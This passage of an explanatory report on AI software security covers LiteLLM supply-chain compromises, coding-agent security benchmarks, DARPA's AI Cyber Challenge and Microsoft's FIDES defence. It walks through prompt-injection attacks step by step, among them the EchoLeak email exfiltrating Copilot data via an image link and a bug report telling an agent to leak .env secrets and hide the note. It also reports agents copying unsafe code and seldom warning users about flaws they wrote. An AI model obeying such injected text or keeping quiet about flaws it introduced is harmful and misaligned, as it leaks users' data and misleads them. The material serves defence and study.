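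Waiting to upgrade also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers checked their 20 most recent releases on PyPI, found no malware and advised users to pin 1.82.6 or an earlier version until they had verified a later one. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks access keys, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Eight of the 20 checked releases fall in that range, including 1.82.6, so operators who stayed on 1.82.6 as advised avoided the malware but were exposed to the injection flaw.

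PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. LiteLLM's developers fear that even prompt updating is becoming too slow, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an exploit from a published patch before users install it. In November they opened a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before the public release. This gives organisations with access time to upgrade, while everyone else keeps running software with a flaw they do not know about. The flaw also stays secret only until someone compares the private version with the public one and shares the difference.

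### Expiring credentials, signatures and build records

Trusted publishing is PyPI's replacement for long-lived upload tokens. Maintainers register the repository and the workflow (the scripted build procedure) that may publish their package. When that workflow runs, the build platform gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns a short-lived upload token. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack. If it had been using it in March, there would have been no permanent PyPI token for the scanner to steal.

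A developer can sign the release itself by computing the file's hash and signing that hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is unchanged and that the key's holder signed it. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with version 1.83.0. A signature check could have exposed the March uploads only if users had run it and LiteLLM had kept its signing key out of the shared environment where the attackers found the other secrets.

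A build attestation is a signed record of the source repository, workflow and platform used to build a piece of software. The March attackers uploaded their files directly, so the files would have had no valid attestation from LiteLLM's workflow, and an installer that required one would have rejected them.

An attack in May showed how attackers can obtain valid attestations for malware. They published 84 malicious files across 42 JavaScript packages from the TanStack project. The security company Endor Labs notes that TanStack's maintainers used two-factor login, trusted publishing and signed attestations. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains how the attackers got past them:

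1. They submitted a proposed change to the code. One of TanStack's workflows ran the proposal with the project's own permissions.
2. The proposal's code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow would later load.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read its identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. SLSA's Level 2, which the npm package index meets, requires a hosted build platform to produce an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from interfering with one another or reaching its signing secrets, and the SLSA project argues that this would have blocked the attack. The TanStack packages' build platform did not isolate builds in this way, although some reports had credited the packages with Level 3. Even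 Level 3 guarantees only that the platform faithfully turned source code into a package, and the source code itself could be malicious.

A simpler warning sign was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. A test had caught a problem, but only after the stolen token was already in use. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

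The same campaign reached mistralai, the Python package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and does not install the package (LiteLLM, 2026).

### A malicious release with a valid signature

By October, LiteLLM had much stricter controls on its releases. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private release repository, trusted publishing, signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Even so, on 21 October the release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. PyPI removed it in under two hours, after about 49,000 downloads.

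The cause dated back to 27 May, when someone put a file containing the master key of an experimental LiteLLM service into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the service and take a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used the owner's access to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

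Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Requiring two people protects a project only if an intruder cannot easily obtain both people's credentials, and here the attacker had obtained both in one break-in.

Anyone who checked only the signature on the Docker image would have accepted it. But according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the build record named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. Software that required the exact repository name could have rejected the image. The attacker could have avoided this mismatch by putting the malware in the genuine repository, but then anyone reading the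 public code might have seen it.

In both attacks, the published package differed from LiteLLM's public source code, which contained no malware. In independent rebuilding, an outside group looks for such differences by building the same version from the public source on its own machines and comparing the result with the official package. The comparison is most useful when builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. Developers often have to remove timestamps and other variable details to achieve this. Rebuilding would not reveal malware in the source itself.

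In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key. Its build now receives a short-lived certificate tied to the build's identity and signs with that. This removes one more secret that a thief could steal and reuse. The change would not have prevented the October release, which LiteLLM's own pipeline signed.

Uninstalling the package does not end such an attack. Datadog advises victims of the March releases to replace every credential the affected machine could reach, check anything they had published from it and rebuild important systems from clean copies. In October, using pip, Python's standard installer, to uninstall the package ran the malware again because pip is a Python program, so LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line first. It is also easy to replace credentials incompletely, as Aqua did before the first attack and LiteLLM did before the second.

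### Bills of materials and signed models

A software bill of materials is a formal, machine-readable list of an application's components, usually with each one's version, supplier and hash. Operators can use it to check quickly for a malicious package. In March, a company could have used these lists to find which of its applications contained LiteLLM, including those that had received it through another framework.

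Component lists would have been less helpful with the build system. An ordinary list of LiteLLM's components would have omitted Trivy, which was a tool in the build pipeline and not part of the finished product. Many build machines also exist for only a few minutes and may have installed a malicious version without leaving it in any product, so LiteLLM's incident page included scripts that search a company's build logs for the two versions.

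An AI bill of materials extends the list to the model. It can include the weights, the base model they came from, any adapters and the training datasets. Model signing protects these files. The developer hashes each file, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it, and the inference engine checks the signature and the files before loading the model. This could have stopped the attack on Google's Vertex AI, in which an intruder could replace a model moments after its upload. The replacement would have failed the check if the developer had signed the original before uploading it and the intruder did not have the signing key.

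A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If a developer signs a pickle file that contains a harmful command, the command still runs, and if poisoned training data has given the model a backdoor, the signature covers the backdoor along with the rest of the weights. Anyone who has the weights can recompute their hash in minutes and compare it with the one listed in an AI bill of materials. The list of training datasets is much harder to confirm from the weights, so a customer usually has to trust the developer.

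## BaxBench and the AI Cyber Challenge: AI as a writer and repairer of code

A signature or component list cannot show whether a release's code has flaws, and AI models now write much of that code. A coding agent is a model that can read a project's files, edit them and run the program. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's statement that such agents produce 75% of its new code, and a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used them daily at work. Model gateways and inference engines are ordinary software, so agents' mistakes can end up in them too. The same models can also search existing code for flaws and repair them.

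### A test of whether code works and whether it is secure

*BaxBench* (2025), by Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues, presents a benchmark that tests whether a program written by AI both works and withstands attack. A model receives a description of a web backend, the part of a web service that runs on the server and answers requests. It has to write each of 28 backends in 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web services) across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks. The benchmark runs the finished program in an isolated environment and sends it ordinary requests to check that it works. Then it runs exploits (attacks) that security experts wrote for that backend. An exploit succeeds only if it has an observable effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. The main score is the share of all tasks in which the program passes every functional test and no exploit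 succeeds.

One of the backends is a calculator. If a user sends "2+3*4", it should return 14. The shortest solution in Python passes the text to eval, a function that runs any text as Python code. This gives the right answer for every sum a tester is likely to try, but an attacker can send a line of Python that reads the server's passwords, and eval will run that too.

A programmer might fix this by rejecting any text that contains characters other than digits, brackets and the signs +, -, * and /. That blocks commands, which need letters. In Python, however, two asterisks mean "to the power of", so an attacker can send 9**9**9. The result has about 370 million digits, and calculating it could tie up the server for a long time. A better version splits the text into numbers and operators, accepts only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and limits the length of the request.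 All three versions return 14 for 2+3*4, so they would all pass a functional test.

In the original results, OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for 62% of tasks, the highest rate of any model. No model wrote code that was both working and secure for more than 35% of tasks. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. A successful exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but the exploits can miss flaws, so these scores are upper limits on security.

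### Results for newer models

Scores on the original tasks have risen a lot. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working programs for 81% of these tasks and working, secure programs for 60%. The paper left out exploits that exhaust a server's resources, as `9**9**9` does, because they often penalised behaviour that the task had not specified. The 60% is therefore not strictly comparable with the earlier 35%.

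The experts' exploits were too lenient to catch some of the remaining failures. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new exploits for the same 28 backends, and these marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one that was unsound. They then used the same method to create 40 new backends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working code in 83% of tasks on these backends, but code that was both working and secure in only 36%. Most of the new backends are larger than the old ones, but the model also scored 36% on the ten simplest, so stricter exploits probably explain much of the drop.

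Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested more recent models on code from existing projects. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each one, they removed the code where the flaw had been and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. The task had three versions, in which the agent filled in a function, wrote whole files or rebuilt a large part of the project. The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing code that was both working and secure, with 25.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 24.7%. Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the study and supplied the computing power, and its own model, one of the six tested, ranked in the middle.

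One failure repeats the mistake in SGLang's message format. The agent Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line program to import archives of files in YAML, a text format for settings and data. It ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The program then passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. By default, the YAML library it used lets a file specify the kind of object to create, much as a pickle does, so an attacker could upload a harmful file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

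The agents did best on flaws that careful coding prevents, avoiding memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in 34% of attempts. They almost never succeeded when the defence depended on a policy that the description did not state, such as which data an answer may reveal (0.7%) or which internal addresses a server may contact (2.4%). An agent given only the functional description would have to guess these policies.

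Endor Labs, which sells security software, reports a similar result on its leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In April 2026, the best agent produced working code in 84.9% of tasks and secure code in 24%.

Wu and colleagues chose places where a serious mistake was possible, and favoured hard ones, so these figures don't imply that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable. Developers had already made the mistake in all 150 cases, so the low scores also don't show that agents write worse code than people. Studies of ordinary code find flaws less often. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public-repository files whose authors credited an AI tool. The scan detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. Scanners look for known patterns and can miss other flaws, so the true rate may be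 higher.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examines the 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 that AI agents submitted to real projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Even the security-related ones introduced a few recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws and text-matching patterns that take extremely long on certain inputs. An agent's changes therefore still need review when their stated aim is to improve security.

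### What a security reminder changes

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working code, without → with reminder | Working and secure code, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
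| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder greatly increased the share of secure code with almost no loss of working code. These models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but did not do so unprompted. Most tasks still ended in failure, and the reminder did little for problems that depend on an unstated policy.

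More specific instructions can improve security further, but they can also lead the model to write fewer working programs. BaxBench includes an "oracle" reminder, which names the weaknesses that the exploits will test. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, reports that this reminder raises the published score of Claude Opus 4.5 from 56.1% to 68.6%. Developers rarely know in advance which attacks to expect, so Farinha, who works at a software-security firm, tried supplying security requirements from Farinha's own manual, which a program selected using the task description. With these requirements, the number of working programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in 28 tasks fell from 26 to 21, while the number that were both working and secure rose from 17 to 18.

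The share of working programs that were secure thus rose from 65% to 86%, but the model wrote fewer working programs, and the total number of secure ones hardly changed. Six programs failed functional tests that the model had passed without the requirements, and in four of these cases the new code was stricter than the test allowed. One rejected the password "pass1" as too short. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark provided. Such strictness may be right in a new service, but in an existing one it could lock out users with old passwords, so a developer would need to plan the change. With only 28 tasks and one attempt at each, chance could also account for some of the differences.

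### Old flaws that agents copy into new code

An agent working on an existing project reads the surrounding code and usually tries to match it. Sun and colleagues, with Swiss government funding, tested whether this spreads flaws. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg, where a memory error had once occurred. They removed the code there and told the agent what the missing part should do. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The researchers then built the project with the agent's code and fed it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

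GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that built and survived the input in 91% of attempts with safe examples nearby, but only 42% with unsafe ones. All five agents did worse with unsafe examples, by 35 percentage points on average. The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a new web backend next to unrelated ones, where they had less need of the existing code. Unsafe backends nearby lowered their scores by about 3 points, and safe ones raised them by about 4.

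Warnings reduced the copying in the C and C++ projects but did not stop it. When the researchers told agents to be careful with existing code or gave them a general security reminder, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. Telling agents to follow the project's style, which many developers would consider harmless, widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. Before the review, GPT-6 Astra had never warned the user about the flaw, and Claude Opus 5.5 had done so in about 12% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worth adding. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Agents could make up such explanations afterwards, but changing the similar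 code changed what they wrote, which supports the explanations in this experiment.

Programmers copied an unsafe message format from one inference engine to another. Agents can copy flaws in the same way, but faster and with less human review. A company that fixes known flaws before it gives a project to an agent also removes bad examples that the agent could copy.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

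DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested AI as a repairer of code in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, describes the entries as systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked on software totalling 54 million lines, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Teams earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw, patches, correct assessments of bug reports, and bundles that matched these to one another.

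According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. Some older reports give lower percentages because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

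The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects. They supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java, according to the slides of DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. For three of the patches, the system had no input that triggered the flaw, which makes it harder to confirm that the patch was needed and that it worked.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The slides count a task as one success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, an assessed report or a bundle, so fixing a flaw from start to finish may require several successes. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. That figure is too high for a single system, because the teams often found the same flaws, but it leaves out the two years of work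 by the people who built the systems.

Most of the winning systems combined language models with other methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Team Atlanta, in first place, and Trail of Bits, in second, used older methods such as fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on many slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. This helps to make up for a weakness of language models, because a crash is hard evidence of a flaw that a model may only suspect. Theori, in third place, relied mainly on models and still found more real flaws in Java projects than any other team. It used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which have since been replaced by newer models.

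### More flaws for maintainers and attackers

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with no more than $10,000 for any one project, and DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with the projects' maintainers. The teams had found 83 vulnerabilities when the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

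For each such finding, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, check the patch and publish a release. Trail of Bits (2025) says its system was more than 90% accurate in the final. At 90%, a volunteer who received 50 reports would still have to work out which five were wrong. The system also produced a patch of over 300 lines, the largest in the competition, and a maintainer would need to understand such a change before accepting it. Reports that include a triggering input and a tested patch are much quicker to check than bare warnings, but they don't help if nobody reads them. This can happen even with confirmed flaws, as CERT/CC's unanswered messages to SGLang's maintainers show.

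Attackers can use the same tools. DARPA released four of the seven systems as free software on the day of the results and promised to release the other three. General-purpose models are useful to attackers even without these systems. Von Arx and colleagues' method produced a complete test for a new web backend, including working exploits, for less than $4 on average. They also note that Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents can discover serious vulnerabilities on their own.

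Defenders have one advantage in that they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. After release, the advantage shifts to attackers. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to fix it, get a maintainer to approve the fix, and then get every user to install the new version. The published patch can also help attackers, as LiteLLM's developers feared. If AI makes flaws easy for everyone to find, a platform's safety will depend more on how quickly its operators can install repairs and how little an intruder can reach in the meantime.

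### What languages, reviews and proofs can guarantee

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Go, Java and Python, prevent ordinary code from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for its data. If the agents in Sun and colleagues' C projects had written in such a language, a missing check would usually have stopped the program with an error instead of letting an attacker corrupt its memory. Code loses this protection where programmers switch it off, as in Ollama, or call a library written in C, as vLLM did to decode images.

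Switching to a memory-safe language also prevents only one kind of mistake. The calculator that passes its input to eval is written in such a language, and an attacker can still take over the server. BaxBench's exploits also succeeded against Rust backends. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents avoided memory errors more often than any other flaw, so switching languages would leave the flaws they avoid less often. The switch is still valuable because it removes a class of flaws, whoever writes the code.

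Automated review, in which a scanner or another model checks the code, covers many more kinds of mistake but doesn't guarantee that the code is free of them. Appen, which sells data and evaluation services for AI, tested 21 models in its *Security Benchmark* on 141 flaws that human experts had confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 88 of them (62.4%), so a clean report from such a reviewer is weak evidence that the code has no flaws. A second reviewer may help if it uses a different model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the best of six agents wrote secure code for 25% of tasks, but 44% of tasks were completed securely by at least one agent, so the agents did not all fail on the same tasks.

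A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. A programmer first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that does not follow, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Unlike a test, which covers the inputs that somebody thought of, a proof can cover every possible input.

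The proof covers only what the specification requires. For the calculator, a programmer might write:

*For every text x that is a valid sum, calculator(x) = the value of x.*

The eval version meets this specification. It gives the right answer to every valid sum, and the specification does not restrict what happens when the text is a command instead. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof that the dangerous calculator is correct. The programmer needs to add a second requirement:

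*For every text x, valid or not, calculator(x) returns a number or an error message and does not touch files, the network or other programs.*

Now the eval version fails, but the version that filters characters could still pass, because nothing limits how long a calculation may take. Stopping 9**9**9 takes a third requirement that sets a maximum running time. Someone has to think of each attack before adding a requirement to stop it, much as BaxBench's score depends on which exploits its experts wrote. Agents that cannot guess an unstated security policy when they write code may also leave it out of a specification, so people need to review the specification even if a machine checks the proof.

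Proofs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system, including the compiler, the operating system and the data. Suppose the insurer had a proof that its mail tool sends claim files only to the address on the customer's record. If an attacker replaced that address with their own, the tool would send the file to the attacker and the proof would still be valid.

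## Microsoft's FIDES: rules outside the model that limit what a deceived agent can do

Even well-written tools can do harm if an attacker deceives the model that uses them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data this way from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. Their attack, EchoLeak, needed only one ordinary-looking email. The same year, Microsoft researchers published FIDES, a defence that assumes attackers will sometimes fool the model and limits what the model can do afterwards.

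### How an email got data out of Copilot

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

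Three controls should have prevented this.

- A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, but the email read like normal business mail and passed.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the ways of writing a link.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses, so the attacker could route the request through it.

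The last failure is the weakness of allowlists that also threatens message formats: an approved item could do more than its reviewers had realised.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not need to do anything. It knew of no real attacks when the flaw became public in June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the kinds of links and images that the attack used. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers exclude outside messages from Copilot in some situations. This protects them more thoroughly, but Copilot then can't use those messages when they are relevant.

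Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacked any one of these could not have leaked data in this way, but it would also be much less useful. FIDES lets an agent have all three but tries to stop it from combining them.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

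Parameterized queries stop SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and a model receives the system prompt, the user's request and a retrieved email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. It has also learned to follow instructions, and an email can contain clear ones. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow them, for example when a colleague has emailed a to-do list.

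*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues showing that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this. It also cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that train the model or screen its text. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

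Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because almost every attempt fails in some situations, while in others an attack succeeds quickly.

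Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from July 2026, in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test of this kind.

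Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. For browser agents using Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios.

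A low success rate still matters when attackers can attack many targets. If the 2.0% rate held for real companies, a criminal who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 companies would break into about 20.

### How FIDES labels data and checks actions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which is built on information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs. The technique labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where the data may go and what it may influence. In FIDES, the model proposes each action, and a separate, conventional program checks the labels to decide whether to carry it out. An attacker's text may persuade the model, but it can't change the program's decision by giving it instructions, because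 the program does not interpret the text as instructions.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). An email from a stranger would be untrusted. The confidentiality label, in its simplest form, is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A salary file might be labeled (T, H), meaning trusted and secret.

The labels form a lattice, an ordering that tells FIDES how to label a combination of data. For any two labels there is a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both:

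T ⊔ U = U

L ⊔ H = H

A summary of the salary file (T, H) and the stranger's email (U, L) is therefore labelled (U, H). It is secret because it may reveal salaries, and untrusted because the stranger may have influenced its content.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is the set of people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the label on its reply is {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. The label prevents an accidental leak here, even though nobody has attacked the agent. If Priya had copied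 Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply.

FIDES has to carry these labels forward as the agent works. After each tool call, the application adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before it requests the next call. Nobody can say exactly which words influenced that request, so FIDES assumes they all did. It gives the conversation the join of all the labels in it, and each new request from the model inherits that label.

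Before every tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a rule for that tool. The two main rules are:

- *Trusted action.* The agent may do something consequential, such as transfer money, only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision.
- *Permitted flow.* The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

An injected instruction can still take effect under the permitted-flow rule, but the rule limits what data an attacker can steal. For most tools that send data, the researchers allowed a call that satisfied either rule. The agent can therefore send a confidential file to an outside lawyer at the user's request, provided no untrusted text has entered the conversation.

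With these parts alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email, because the whole conversation would become untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem with hidden variables. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data separately and shows the model only a name for it, such as "email_1". For example, if a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague, the model can call the sending tool with the three names without reading the emails. FIDES then inserts the text, and the conversation stays trusted.

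A model has to read the emails to summarise them, so FIDES gives that job to a quarantined model with no tools. The summary goes into another hidden variable, labelled untrusted. An injected instruction could spoil the summary, but it could not choose the recipient or start another action. FIDES takes this arrangement from a design Willison proposed in 2023.

For some tasks, the main model needs information from the emails. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show the main model that answer. An attacker can still cause a false "yes", but can't fit a new instruction into it. A company may decide that this much influence is acceptable. If the main model needs more detail, it can open the variable and read the full text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

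### A malicious bug report, label by label

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read reports, read and write the project's files, and post public comments. An attacker submits a believable report about a failed build that ends with a note disguised as a system message. The note tells the agent to read .env, a file where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to post the contents as a comment, and not to mention the note.

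The developer has set three rules: anything the agent reads from the project's files is private, comments may contain only public data, and the agent may write files only if the conversation is trusted. Hidden variables are switched off in this example, so the model reads the note and follows it.

| Step | Label of the new data | Conversation afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to handle the report | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | None needed |
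| Agent reads the report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Agent reads .env | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Agent tries to post the contents | None | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public data |

If the note had told the agent to overwrite a project file, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the conversation had been untrusted since the agent read the report.

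FIDES let the deceived agent read the passwords, which is safe only as long as every tool that can send data out has a suitable rule. If the developer later added a web search tool without one, the note could make the agent search for the password, which would send it to the search company. The rule for comments checks only confidentiality, so a deceived agent could still post a misleading comment made up of public text, unless the developer also blocked that tool in untrusted conversations.

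By default, the released software hides untrusted text from the main model. The quarantined model would summarise the report and the main model, which has tools, would see only a reference to it, so the note would never reach the main model. This requires a second model call, and the agent has to work from a summary that may leave out a detail a programmer needs.

FIDES would have stopped EchoLeak only if it had counted an image in Copilot's answer as a way to send data out. The basic design in the 2025 paper treats answers to the user as harmless and checks only tool calls, although Costa and colleagues note that a developer can add a check on answers. Microsoft now suggests treating links to unapproved addresses as public channels. But EchoLeak's image request went to an approved Teams address, so the developer would have had to treat that address as a public channel too.

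### Attacks stopped and tasks completed on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the workplace chat program Slack. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 attack goals. The researchers paired each task with every attack goal in the same setting and hid the attacker's instructions in data that the agent might read. These instructions named the agent's tools, as if the attacker knew the system well.

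With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, an unprotected agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions. Having the model discard the tools it did not need before starting work reduced this to 20. FIDES allowed 21 attacks with its checks switched off and none with them on. No attack succeeded against the basic agent either when the researchers gave it the same checks. The checks therefore provided the security, while the hidden variables and the quarantined model helped the agent get more work done under them.

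The next table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. These agents used o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o.

| Setting | No protection | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

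FIDES regained much of the task completion lost to the checks, but its agent still completed only about 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected one. With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged 50%. That model often confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily, so a better model loses fewer tasks to the protection. In the travel setting, FIDES did worse than the checks alone because many travel tools were allowed to run in untrusted conversations anyway, and hiding the data only made the work harder.

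Some of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. An attacker who can change the file can change the payment, so a rule that blocks the attack also blocks the legitimate task. The researchers did not try to make FIDES efficient and give no overall figure for the time or money it takes, but they say that calls to the quarantined model slow the agent down and use more tokens.

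The labels in this test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer labeling a real system does not know which fields attackers will use.

### The 2026 release and the people who approve exceptions

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, and in the server that connects agents to GitHub. The server labels content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. These defaults save developers work, but they can mislabel content. If an employee copied a stranger's bug report into a private project, the agent would treat it as trusted.

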